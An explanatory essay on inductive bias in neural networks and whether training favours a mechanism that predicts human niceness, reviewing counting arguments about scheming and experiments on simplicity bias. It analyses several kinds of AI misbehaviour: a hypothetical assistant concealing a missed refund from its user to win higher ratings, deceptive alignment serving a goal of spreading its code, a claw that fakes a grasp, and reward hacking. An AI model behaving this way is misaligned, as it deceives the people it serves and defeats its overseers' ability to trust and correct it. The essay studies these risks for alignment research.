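# Inductive biases in neural network training, and whether they favour predicting human niceness over other internal mechanisms

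## What does it mean for training to favour one internal mechanism over another?

Inductive bias is the tendency of a learning process to pick some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Every machine learning method has one, but nobody can yet fully describe the inductive bias of artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. Inductive bias matters to AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to try to do what people want, because developers teach an assistant to treat people well by rewarding good behaviour. Quite different internal mechanisms (the computations inside a network that produce its behaviour) could earn that reward but lead to different behaviour after training. Researchers disagree about which mechanisms training tends to produce, and in particular about niceness, which means acting out of concern for what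 other people want and how they fare, roughly as kind humans do.

### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function, y = f(x; w). In a language model, the input x is text and the output y is a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The weights w are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine which function the network computes. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

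Developers first choose a loss L(w), a number that is lower when a network with weights w produces better outputs. Gradient descent then reduces the loss in small steps. At each step, a computer calculates how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The new weights are w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the list of these slopes and η is a small step size. The loss measures how good the outputs are, but nothing in the procedure specifies how the network should produce them.

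A language model is trained in stages. In pretraining, the network processes a very large amount of text, and the loss penalises it for giving a low probability to the word that actually came next. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no settled role. Fine-tuning then turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Some fine-tuning trains the network to imitate good replies. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which the network writes replies, an overseer scores them, and the update makes high-scoring replies more probable. The overseer may be a person or a second network trained on people's ratings.

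The score, or reward, is a number in the update rule. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, says that rewarding an act strengthens whichever circuits in the network made the act more likely. If a robot earns reward for picking up trash, training strengthens the circuit that moves the arm when trash is in view. It would equally strengthen a circuit that moved the arm for some other reason.

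### What the data leave open

Someone who sees the numbers 1, 2, 4 may guess that each number is double the last, so 8 comes next. The rule "add 1, then 2, then 3" also fits and gives 7, so the three numbers alone don't determine which rule is right.

Neural networks face the same problem, but the solutions that fit their training data can disagree in far more ways. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same reward in training, but in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the two goals lead the agent to different places.

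Another of their examples is less obvious. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. Because the reward arrives with the light, an attentive observer could work out that the light is what counts. But a network that aims at button presses and one that aims at light will both press the button as often as they can, so they get the same score. Apart from some coarse penalties on the weights, training selects only on that score. So even when the data show what the reward depends on, training may not select the mechanism that aims at it.

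Experiments have produced the same divergence on a small scale. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for collecting keys and opening boxes with them. Its training environment had more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. In a test environment with more keys than boxes, the agent kept competently collecting keys it had no use for. This behaviour came from an accidental correlation in a toy environment, so it is weak evidence of how often large models will go wrong, but it shows that skill can carry over to a new setting when the intended aim does not.

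Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that many choices of a network's weights can reach an equally low loss, and that some of them solve the task in qualitatively different ways. They argue that differences in behaviour on new inputs come from these differences in internal algorithms, so behavioural tests alone cannot give assurance about a system that many people will use in many settings.

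When several generalisations fit the training data, inductive bias determines which one a network learns. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whom *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes, used "bias" to mean any basis for preferring one generalisation over another, other than consistency with the examples the learner has seen. A learner needs some bias in this sense, because it could otherwise only repeat its training examples and not make predictions about new cases. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) attributes inductive bias to the network's architecture, the algorithm that updates its weights and the loss function, and adds that researchers may not understand all of the resulting biases well.

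Some biases are absolute: a learner that can only draw straight lines will never fit y = x², however much data it gets. Others are preferences, and *How to Shift Bias* proposes measuring a preference's strength by the number of training examples needed to overcome it. Preferences are what matter here, since a large network can presumably represent any of the mechanisms in dispute. Bias has less influence on the result when the data are more varied, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) makes the converse point that a small sample and a complex problem call for a stronger bias. But the data have to vary in ways that distinguish the mechanisms, so a million more mazes with red doors would not help.

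Developers can already predict a model's final pretraining loss with reasonable accuracy from its size and the computing power available. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this predictability as an exception, and argue that the field is far from a scientific theory of why training produces the behaviours it does. A forecast of loss cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that reach the same loss.

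### An assistant rewarded for treating people well

Suppose a company fine-tunes a base model into an assistant that handles people's household paperwork. Overseers read samples of its work and give high ratings when it treats the user well by being patient and honest and noticing what they need. By the end of training, it gets top ratings on nearly everything.

After release, the assistant is writing a monthly summary for an elderly user when it finds that it missed a deadline in March, which cost him a £400 refund. He does not know about the mistake. The overseer will read the summary but not the records behind it, and will rate it higher if it leaves out the loss. Nothing like this came up in training. What the assistant does depends on which internal mechanism training produced.

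The assistant may have a niceness predictor, a mechanism that predicts what a nice human would do or favour and bases the reply on that prediction. A kind bookkeeper who found such a mistake would admit it and try to recover the money. An assistant with this mechanism therefore tells the user about the refund, and gets a lower rating for doing so.

An approval predictor works similarly but has a different target. It predicts what the overseer will rate highly, mistakes included, and acts on that. The two targets coincided throughout training because the overseers could see enough to reward real kindness. Here the targets differ, and the summary omits the refund. Ngo and colleagues describe a real and much simpler case, in which human raters trained a simulated claw to grasp a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, where it looked like it was grasping the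 ball. It didn't need a model of its raters to learn this, because they rewarded the appearance of a grasp.

The assistant could also be a planner. It generates several courses of action, predicts their results and picks the best by some standard, which may be as crude as the expected rating. In this case, the limited range of plans it searches protects the user. Training exercised certain kinds of plan, such as explaining, asking, correcting a form and apologising. A planner confined to those kinds reports the missed refund because reporting is the familiar response to an error, and it never considers concealment. The protection fails if the search widens, or if a familiar plan also happens to conceal the error. For example, an assistant that often omits small items to keep a summary short might omit the missed refund.

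Good behaviour can serve a goal that has nothing to do with users. Suppose the network's weights encode the goal of having as many computers as possible run its code, along with the knowledge that developers retrain or withdraw assistants that misbehave. The assistant then has reason to treat people well for as long as training lasts. Behaving well in training to protect a different goal, which the model will pursue later, is called deceptive alignment. Faced with the missed refund, this assistant hides the loss if discovery is unlikely and a clean record would bring wider access, and confesses if a reputation for honesty would serve its goal better. An honest summary would therefore not show that such a goal was absent.

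Or the network may have no overall target, only a patchwork of habits, each with its own trigger. One habit produces an apology when the user is upset, another produces a frank answer to a direct question, and a third keeps monthly summaries short and cheerful. If the user asks whether anything has gone wrong, the assistant tells him. If he only asks for the summary, the assistant leaves out the refund, and no part of the network represents the omission as a deception. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an experimental model from researchers at the AI company Anthropic that exploited flaws in its reward when writing code but behaved well in conversation, which is roughly how a patchwork looks from outside.

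These are idealised types, and a real network could mix them. Three correspond to families in Mallen and Shlegeris's essay. "Reward-seekers" resemble the approval predictor, "schemers" pursue an unrelated goal through good behaviour, and "kludges" are patchworks. They say all three can earn the highest reward available. A mechanism that follows the developers' real intention earns somewhat less whenever the ratings contain errors, but they do not think this rules it out, because training rarely pushes behaviour all the way to the maximum. They attribute whatever reward does not explain to "implicit priors" over mechanisms. Their term is close to "inductive bias" as used here, but it also covers the habits a model brings from pretraining.

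Training that keeps presenting new kinds of task puts a patchwork of narrow habits at a disadvantage. A habit that fits one kind of task doesn't help with the next, while a general mechanism earns reward on both and grows stronger each time. Mallen and Shlegeris give this as a reason to expect fewer narrow habits, but they add that one habit per reward scheme may be enough if developers use only a handful of schemes.

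Mallen's follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), argues that the distinction matters even after an assistant has been caught misbehaving, because the cause of the misbehaviour affects what we should expect from the model later. A model that cheats on coding tests because of a few narrow habits is unlikely to develop unprecedented strategies as it becomes more capable, but one that cheats because it pursues reward for its own sake has an incentive to find them.

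There is little dispute that rival mechanisms exist. Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about alignment, asserts in *Niceness is unnatural* that our ancestors could have gained the benefits of kindness in many ways without being kind. Even if he is right, it remains an open question how many of the alternatives gradient descent can reach, and how strongly it favours one over another.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

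The approval predictor and the niceness predictor in the example differ in which prediction controls the choice. The approval predictor may also predict that the user would want to hear about his £400, and it may predict his disappointment as accurately as the niceness predictor does, just as a successful confidence trickster reads people well.

Ngo and colleagues define a network as having internally represented goals if it meets three conditions. It represents outcomes, meaning features of the world that its behaviour could influence. It represents predictions about which actions lead to which outcomes. And it consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will bring about some favoured set of outcomes. Only the third condition concerns which outcomes the network favours, so a network could have the knowledge of human welfare that the first two require and still choose actions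 that it predicts will lead to high ratings.

In conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assumed that sufficiently sophisticated models will understand human morality in detail. But he argued that if training has forced a model to say certain things, its saying them is weak evidence about the criteria it uses to choose between plans. If a model answers every ethical question well, we can therefore conclude that it has the knowledge a niceness predictor would need, which leaves training less to build, but not that this knowledge determines how the model acts.

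A niceness predictor "cares" about what people want, in this functional sense, if its prediction of what a kind person would do reliably determines what it does, including when nobody is checking. This use of the word does not imply that the predictor has feelings.

### Measuring complexity in bits

Arguments about which mechanism training favours often depend on which is simpler, with simplicity measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding one item among eight takes three such questions, because each answer halves the number of remaining items, from eight to four to two to one. So singling out one possibility among 2ⁿ takes n bits. Hubinger and colleagues also use bits to measure the work a search does, counting how many times it halves the space of candidates.

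The description length of a thing is the number of bits in the shortest description that picks it out. In a maze, an example Hubinger and colleagues also use, a route might pass 1,000 junctions that each offer a left or a right turn. If the turns follow no pattern, writing them down takes 1,000 bits. The instruction "follow the left-hand wall" has 25 characters, counting spaces, so it takes 200 bits at the usual 8 bits per character. If the entrance and exit are both on the outer wall, this instruction leads to the exit of this maze and any other like it. A learner that prefers short descriptions will therefore choose the general rule over the list of turns, even if it has seen only one maze.

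In the simplest idealisation, each extra bit of length halves the weight that a learner gives a mechanism before seeing any data. A mechanism that needs 10 more bits than its rival therefore starts at a disadvantage of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Ten bits of evidence against the rival would bring the two level, and more would reverse the disadvantage. But an example on which both mechanisms give the same output provides no evidence for choosing between them. If the overseers of the paperwork assistant never present a case in which kindness and approval diverge, no amount of training will change a 10-bit advantage for either one.

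When an argument counts bits, the count depends on the language of the description. The wall-following rule is short for a reader who already knows what a wall is, but would need a longer explanation for one who doesn't. Similarly, a network that already contains 1,024 equally accessible concepts needs only 10 bits to single out one of them, however long it would take to define that concept from scratch.

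Mallen and Shlegeris point out that arguments from simplicity have usually counted only the bits needed to describe a goal, although the whole configuration of weights that pursues the goal has a description length too. "Run on as many computers as possible" is a short phrase, but an assistant that treats people well because it has that goal also needs the machinery to work out, case by case, that good behaviour serves it.

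## Does the number of possible unfriendly minds show that training will find one?

Soares's claim that many mechanisms could have served the same function as kindness suggests a counting argument, in which an outcome is held to be likely because most of the possibilities are of that kind. A mind that does well in training could have any of an enormous number of goals. Only a few of those would be good for people, so training will probably produce a mind with one of the others.

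In December 2023, Soares discussed this argument online with Ronny Fernandez, who had changed his mind about parts of it after talking to Quintin Pope, a critic of the case for AI doom. Soares and Fernandez both thought that a network was very unlikely to turn out well if nobody tried to align it, but they disagreed about how to estimate the probability.

### Ten thousand bits or a hundred

Fernandez said that he used to put the chance of alignment by default at about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Soares took him to mean that a full description of human values takes about 10,000 bits in Python. A search that picks programs at random has a 1/2 chance of getting each bit right, so it succeeds on average once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ attempts. Fernandez still defended this reasoning for a random search over Python programs. But gradient descent doesn't search that way, and Soares understood him to be leaving open the possibility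 that human values take very few bits to specify in a neural network.

Soares replied that he could see enough ways for a network to turn out that the chance of alignment by default was still no better than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. He meant alignment by default in a very strong sense, in which developers take any network that performs well at some task and make no attempt to align it. That could work if the human way of doing the task were almost the only way. A comparison with flight in the dialogue counts against this. Someone could insist that every flying device must flap its wings, but that would not change how aeroplanes are designed.

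To illustrate his figure, Soares imagined at least 33 settings with at least 10 options each, all of which have to be right before the AI does anything valuable with the future. That makes at least 10³³ combinations, and 10³³ is about 2¹¹⁰. If only one combination is right, a random draw has less than a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of finding it.

This calculation multiplies 1/10 by itself 33 times, which is correct only if the settings are independent and every option is equally likely. Other assumptions give very different results, even though every row below has 10³³ combinations, of which only one is right.

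| Assumption about the 33 settings | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| Independent, with all 10 options equally likely | 1 in 10³³ |
| Three groups of 11, where one right setting makes its whole group right | 1 in 1,000 |
| A single cause fixes all 33 together | 1 in 10 |
| Independent, but training picks the right option 95% of the time | about 18% |

Settings might be correlated because one part of a network serves several purposes. If the same circuit governs honesty towards friends and honesty towards strangers, training that gets one right will get the other right too. Correlation alone can't raise the chance above 1 in 10, because the first setting still has to come out right. The last row instead requires training that favours the right option. Correlation can also lower the chance, possibly below 1 in 10³³, if getting one setting right tends to make another wrong.

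One reader of the dialogue argued that the numbers discredited the whole method, because anyone who moves away from a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ has admitted to an almost unimaginable error and should distrust whatever produced it. Soares answered that neither figure was meant as betting odds, and that his own odds would be nowhere near 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for three reasons: people will at least try to align their systems, the settings may be correlated, and he could be wrong about the biases of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random sample of the data. Each of these has a probability far above 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If someone sees one chance in a million that the settings all move together, as in the third row of the table, then the overall chance is at least one in ten million, and the original 10⁻³³ no longer affects the answer.

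Soares also said that he didn't think alignment was all that hard. His pessimism came from a sense that there are many hurdles and that humanity will fail at least one. He had offered the 2⁻¹⁰⁰ figure to find out where he and Fernandez disagreed about the number of possible computer programs, weighted by length, and the number of possible trained models, weighted by how accessible each is to SGD.

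### Bits relative to what?

Fernandez arrived at the figure of 10,000 bits by counting the bits needed to specify human values relative to Python's standard library, a collection of ready-made code for jobs such as sorting lists and handling dates. Soares's main objection is that the relevant number is how many bits it takes to specify human values given the training observations.

The difference could be very large, because a language model's training text contains many descriptions of what people want, resent and forgive. If the text made about a million patterns equally accessible, singling out human values would take about 20 bits instead of 10,000. If only eight of those patterns fit the assistant's ratings, three more bits would be enough to choose among them.

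Needing fewer bits does not make human values the likely result, because the training observations shorten the descriptions of rival targets too. Text that describes kindness, for example, also describes flattery and reputation. The likely result depends on how many bits human values need compared with the simplest rivals that fit the same data. Neither Fernandez's figure nor Soares's measures this, and Soares gave his 100 bits before he raised the correction.

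The two also discussed whether anyone could state the argument formally. Soares's basic thought was that a model can do well in training in many ways, but he didn't know how to formalise that. One reader suggested testing it instead, by training many models and checking whether they generalise similarly.

### The same argument about overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a February 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, disputes a version of the argument from Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*. Carlsmith calls deceptively aligned models "schemers".

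Carlsmith distinguishes a strict counting argument from a hazy one. In the strict version, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can earn it with almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well for now. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among high-reward models, so we should expect SGD to select a schemer, other things equal. In the hazy version, a model could end up a schemer in lots of ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith finds the hazy version more compelling, though he admits it is "not especially principled".

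Training data can't reduce this count as easily as the count of Soares's combinations. A training example may rule out one option for a setting. But a competent schemer gives the right answer on every example whatever its goal, so the examples don't rule out any of its possible goals.

Belrose and Pope reply that the strict argument would also predict, wrongly, that training produces networks that overfit, meaning they match their training examples but do badly on new ones. There are "more" networks that overfit because they can do almost anything on new examples, while networks that generalise well must compute fairly specific functions.

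Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained a network to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of possible functions is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. The training set had 992 problems. Counting only the functions that get all 992 right shortens that number by only about 4,267 digits, and a learner that picked at random among those functions would answer about one new question in 20,000 correctly. Yet networks trained on this task generalise to problems they haven't seen.

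According to Belrose and Pope, wider networks usually generalise better and never worse, provided that developers scale the initial weights and the learning rate (the step size) to suit the width. Counting functions also leads to the wrong prediction here, that larger networks will generalise worse because they can represent more functions, most of them bad.

Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by adding a term to the loss that rewarded failure on held-out examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on a separate test. Their weights were usually close to those of networks that generalised well. So bad solutions exist near the ones that SGD finds, but ordinary training avoids them.

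### What "at random" means

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for the faces of a die because manufacturers make dice to land on each face equally often. It fails for the angle at which a die comes to rest, since a die almost never stops on a corner. The rule would also let us give any event a 50% chance by listing two possibilities, that it happens and that it doesn't.

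Bertrand's paradox, which they cite, shows that the difficulty remains even when every way of dividing up the possibilities looks reasonable. It involves a circle of radius r and an equilateral triangle inside it, with all three corners on the circle. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

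One method is to choose both ends of the chord at random on the circumference. We can then turn the triangle so that one corner lies on the first end. The corners cut the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its second end falls on the arc opposite the first end, so the probability is 1/3.

We could instead choose a random radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. Each side of the triangle is r/2 from the centre, and chords nearer the centre are longer. So the chord is longer than a side if the point falls on the inner half of the radius, which has probability 1/2.

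Or we could choose a random point inside the circle and draw the chord with that point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint lies within r/2 of the centre. That inner disc has an area of π(r/2)² = πr²/4, a quarter of the circle's area, so the probability is 1/4.

All of these calculations are correct, but each spreads probability evenly over a different quantity. A random point on a radius is equally likely to fall in the inner or outer half, but a random point in the disc is usually more than halfway out, because most of the area is there. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord.

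Counting minds raises the same problem. We could count goals as phrases in English, as Python programs, as functions from situations to actions, or as settings of a network's weights, and friendly goals may take up a different share each time. Suppose a program is a string of 10 bits and ignores any bits it doesn't need. Then 2⁷ = 128 strings implement a rule that needs three bits, because the other seven can take any value, but only two strings implement a rule that needs nine. If we count rules, the two are equally likely, but a string drawn at random is 64 times as likely to implement the simpler one. If network weights work similarly, counting weight settings can predict good generalisation in the addition task, even though counting functions predicts failure.

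Hubinger made this kind of objection to Belrose and Pope. He argued that counting functions leads to the wrong prediction about overfitting because functions are the wrong things to count. He would be happy to count settings of the weights, but he doesn't think anyone understands them well enough to do it effectively. Alex Turner is much harsher in his March 2024 memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, where he says the counting argument provides roughly zero evidence for scheming. But, much like Hubinger, he thinks a repaired argument would have to compare the volume of weight settings that lead to scheming with the volume of those that don't. He adds that he is not offering a positive case that alignment is easy.

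One could also defend a count over goals by following the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would allow indifference only for variables that explain the others. If a model had a "goal slot" that determined the rest of its behaviour, we could spread our probability over what might fill the slot without doing the same for behaviour, and the comparison with overfitting would no longer hold. Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's view and also deny that networks will have such a slot. They regard talk of goals as a way of describing patterns in behaviour.

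Their example is a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a second network estimates how likely each plan is to cause a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the model proposed an enormous number of plans, they expect the system would pick ones that fool the second network, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the managers into cancelling all surgery, even though this would also prevent lawsuits. Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain some behaviour, such as when he books a flight to New York because he wants to go there.

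Each description could be true of some networks. A network made up of many separate habits has no distinct component that holds a goal, while a planner that scores its options has something closer to one. Counting possible goals therefore assumes part of the answer to which mechanism training produces.

### Does the failure over overfitting carry across?

Carlsmith accepted that the principle of indifference has serious problems, but he asked what should replace it. If we know only that one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, we are tempted to spread our suspicion widely, even though nobody set the town up to pick a murderer at random.

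He also doubted that the overfitting result is much evidence about scheming. Suppose that Bob ate at a restaurant on Saturday, in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food, since 91% of the restaurants are Chinese, though Carlsmith doesn't insist on an exact figure. The city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that Bob played golf the week before. Counting venues would have led us to wrongly expect that he went to the cinema, but his choice of golf gives us little reason to think that he avoids Chinese restaurants.

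The overfitting result counts against scheming only if it shows that SGD favours some property that schemers lack. Carlsmith said he hadn't yet heard what that property was. If SGD favours networks that behave similarly on old and new data, a schemer might qualify, since it pursues the same goal on both. If SGD favours simple networks, we still need to know whether schemers are simple. So the analogy with overfitting doesn't by itself refute the hazy argument. But Carlsmith added that good evidence about what SGD favours could quickly outweigh any count, because counting is only a way to reason when there is little else to go on.

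A different answer to Belrose and Pope is that researchers avoided overfitting by working on it. The commenter who proposed this admitted to knowing little of the history, but suggested that the first attempts at training networks probably did overfit and that people then found techniques to prevent it. If so, their success doesn't show that the original worry was unreasonable. Nobody has yet developed the corresponding techniques for scheming. The argument is stronger because overfitting is easier to detect than scheming. Researchers can detect overfitting by testing a network on examples they kept out of training, and then change the method and try again, but a capable schemer would pass that test.

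Besides criticising the counting argument, Belrose and Pope suggest a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less that scheming will emerge spontaneously. Their objections do not support a figure that low, because showing that a count provides no evidence for scheming only removes one reason to expect it. Carlsmith noted that his report contains two further arguments, about the path that training takes, which do not just restate the counting argument. Belrose and Pope do offer some brief positive evidence against scheming, including networks' tendency to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. Support for the low figure would need to come from evidence of that kind.

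### Rare goals and selective training

Defenders of the argument can reply to Bertrand's paradox that we don't need to know the right measure if every reasonable measure gives a similar result. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, one commenter claims that most goals differ from human values on all the measures that people can define reasonably well. The three answers to the chord problem range from 1/4 to 1/2, and none is close to one in a million. Similarly, different measures could give different shares of friendly goals that are all extremely small.

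If the weights of a language model far larger than any that exists were set at random, only a very small fraction of the possible settings would make it superintelligent, and presumably only a very small fraction of those would also make it friendly. For friendly settings to be common, the method of choosing weights would need a lot of specific information built into it.

This is plausible, but training puts a lot of specific information into the weights. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue about the same dispute, a character called Simplicia points out that the vast majority of programs don't produce fluent English, yet training found GPT-4. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the argument to the creationist claim that a working protein is basically impossible to find at random because hardly any of the possible amino acid sequences would work. Training doesn't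 choose whole networks at random, just as evolution doesn't choose whole sequences at random. Few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would also give it legs, but natural selection has produced many clever animals with legs.

These comparisons show that selection can find rare things, but not that it will find every rare thing we want. Pretraining scores a network on each word of English it predicts, so bad grammar raises its loss. But a niceness predictor and an approval predictor get the same score on examples where they behave alike.

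Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of learning to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem, because those episodes distinguished between the two obvious rules. Astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes, but the agent went for the coin, so the number of other possibilities made no practical difference.

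Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion that this reassurance doesn't extend to models that scheme. The game-playing agent was far too simple to work out that collecting coins in training would serve some other goal. A model that could work this out would collect the coin wherever the researchers put it. Byrnes granted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if such scheming is ruled out for other reasons, and he wasn't sure that it was a good way to think about current language models. Much of the disagreement about counting is therefore about whether training will produce models that understand their situation and have a reason to hide their goals.

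Soares's 33 settings illustrate what a count can still establish. Suppose the overseers' ratings reliably correct 30 of them. The 10³³ combinations shrink to 10³ = 1,000, all of which earn the same ratings. If one of the remaining settings determines whether the assistant admits a mistake that nobody else could discover, the assistant's excellent record on the other 30 is no evidence that this one is right. The count shows that something other than the ratings must determine the last three settings, whether that is more varied data, habits from pretraining or the network's inductive bias. It doesn't show that the chance of getting all three right is one in 1,000, because that would again require the settings to be independent and their options equally likely. It also doesn't justify starting from 50%, which comes from dividing the possibilities into "friendly" and "unfriendly" and treating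 the two as equally likely.

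## What kinds of functions do neural networks prefer to learn?

Hubinger and Turner both thought that a sound counting argument would have to compare settings of the weights, because training searches through those settings. That comparison isn't feasible for a large language model. But with a very small network, researchers can set the weights at random millions of times and record which function the network computes each time. Simple functions come up far more often than they would if every possible function were equally likely.

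### Random weights favour simple functions

Each setting of a network's weights makes it compute one function, but many settings can produce the same function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) estimated what share of the settings produces each function, using a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one binary output.

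Seven binary inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations. A function gives an output of 0 or 1 for each combination, so we can write it as a list of 128 outputs. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network could express almost all of them. The rule "copy the first input" gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which takes only a few words to describe. Most lists look like 128 coin flips and have no description much shorter than the list.

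Some functions came up again and again. If every function were equally likely, each would have a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁸, and even the largest sample, ten billion random settings, would almost certainly contain no repeats. The results fit a simple curve well, in which the most common function has a probability of about 1/89, the second most common has half that probability, the third has a third of it, and so on. Extending this curve to functions too rare to observe gives probabilities that span about 39 orders of magnitude.

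The common functions were simple ones, as a theoretical bound had predicted:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, and K(f) is the complexity of f. Ideally, K(f) would be the Kolmogorov complexity of f, which is the length of the shortest computer program that computes f. No algorithm can calculate that in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a list keeps repeating earlier stretches of itself. The constants a and b depend on the network's design but not on the function. The constant a sets how steeply the limit falls with each bit of complexity, and b moves the whole limit up or down. If a is 1, each extra bit halves the limit, the same penalty as in the idealised learner described earlier.

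The bound limits how common a complicated function can be, but it does not guarantee that a particular simple function will be common. The theory implies that any bias a network has will take this form, but experiments were needed to show that the bias exists. The result hardly changed when Valle Pérez and colleagues drew the weights from different distributions. They also found a similar pattern in a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs, using a different measure of complexity. The measures agreed broadly but not perfectly, and they left open which one best captures real-world regularities.

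A large network can learn a simple function. In the experiments in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalised best had around 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the data.

### Does gradient descent add a preference of its own?

Developers train networks rather than choosing their weights at random, so the bias of random weights matters only if it survives training. It would survive if developers trained by guesswork, drawing random weights repeatedly until a setting got every training example right. This procedure would rule out every function that makes a mistake on the training examples, and the remaining functions would keep their relative probabilities. In Bayesian terms, P(f), the probability of each function before any data, is the prior, and the resulting distribution is the posterior.

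Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared this posterior with what SGD finds. They trained a network a million times, from different random starting points, to sort images of handwritten digits into odd and even, using 10,000 training images. After each run, they recorded how the network labelled 100 new images, and counted each of the roughly 10³⁰ possible patterns of labels as a different function. They also took a million samples from the posterior. Random guessing would have been far too slow with 10,000 training images, so they used an approximation of the posterior that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

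The two methods mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions found in both samples made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. In each case, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the total. SGD usually found these common functions at rates within a factor of ten of their posterior probabilities. The agreement also held, sometimes more loosely, for pictures of clothing, film reviews and several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from how weights map to functions, with SGD making smaller adjustments.

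Those adjustments could still matter for alignment. The remaining 2.3% of SGD runs, about 23,000, ended in patterns that never appeared in the posterior sample. This made little difference to the average error on new images, which was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. But a claim that training almost never produces a certain kind of mechanism needs more precision than this. The experiment also could not distinguish between mechanisms that gave the same 100 labels, because it counted them as one function.

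An idealised version of gradient descent, with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, matched SGD less well, missing functions that accounted for about a third of SGD's results. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the difference in step size was the cause, which would mean that some details of the training procedure affect which functions the network learns.

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks without gradients. One of their methods was the guesswork described above. Another, called pattern search, tries changes to the weights. With small training sets, these methods reached about the same accuracy on new examples as SGD. The slides from their 2023 conference talk show guesswork on 16 images from two classes, and pattern search on 100 to 1,000 images. A random network that labelled each image by a coin flip would get all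 16 right about once in 65,000 tries, and each further image would double the expected number of tries. So guesswork can show that gradients aren't necessary for generalisation in small problems, but nobody could run the same test on the training data of a language model.

Many researchers attribute generalisation more to gradient descent. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a widespread belief that gradient-based training prefers solutions that generalise well, and reviews a large body of mathematical work on that preference. The two views are compatible if the choice of training method only refines an existing bias. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, 11 gradient-based methods and two others all produced networks that generalised far better than a linear model, though some did better than others. The dispute continues in theoretical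 work such as *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), and in *Deep lifts: Neural networks can generalize even with the dumbest optimizer* (2026).

### How strong does the bias have to be?

Evidence that networks favour simple functions and also generalise well does not show that the bias towards simplicity causes the good generalisation. Testing this requires changing the strength of the bias, which Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

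They returned to functions of seven binary inputs, trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations, and tested them on the other 64. As in the addition task, a learner that picks randomly among the functions that fit the training set does no better than chance on the test. With one type of network unit, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens the preference for simple functions. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint of the paper, compares a network with a normal spread of starting weights to one with a spread eight times as wide.

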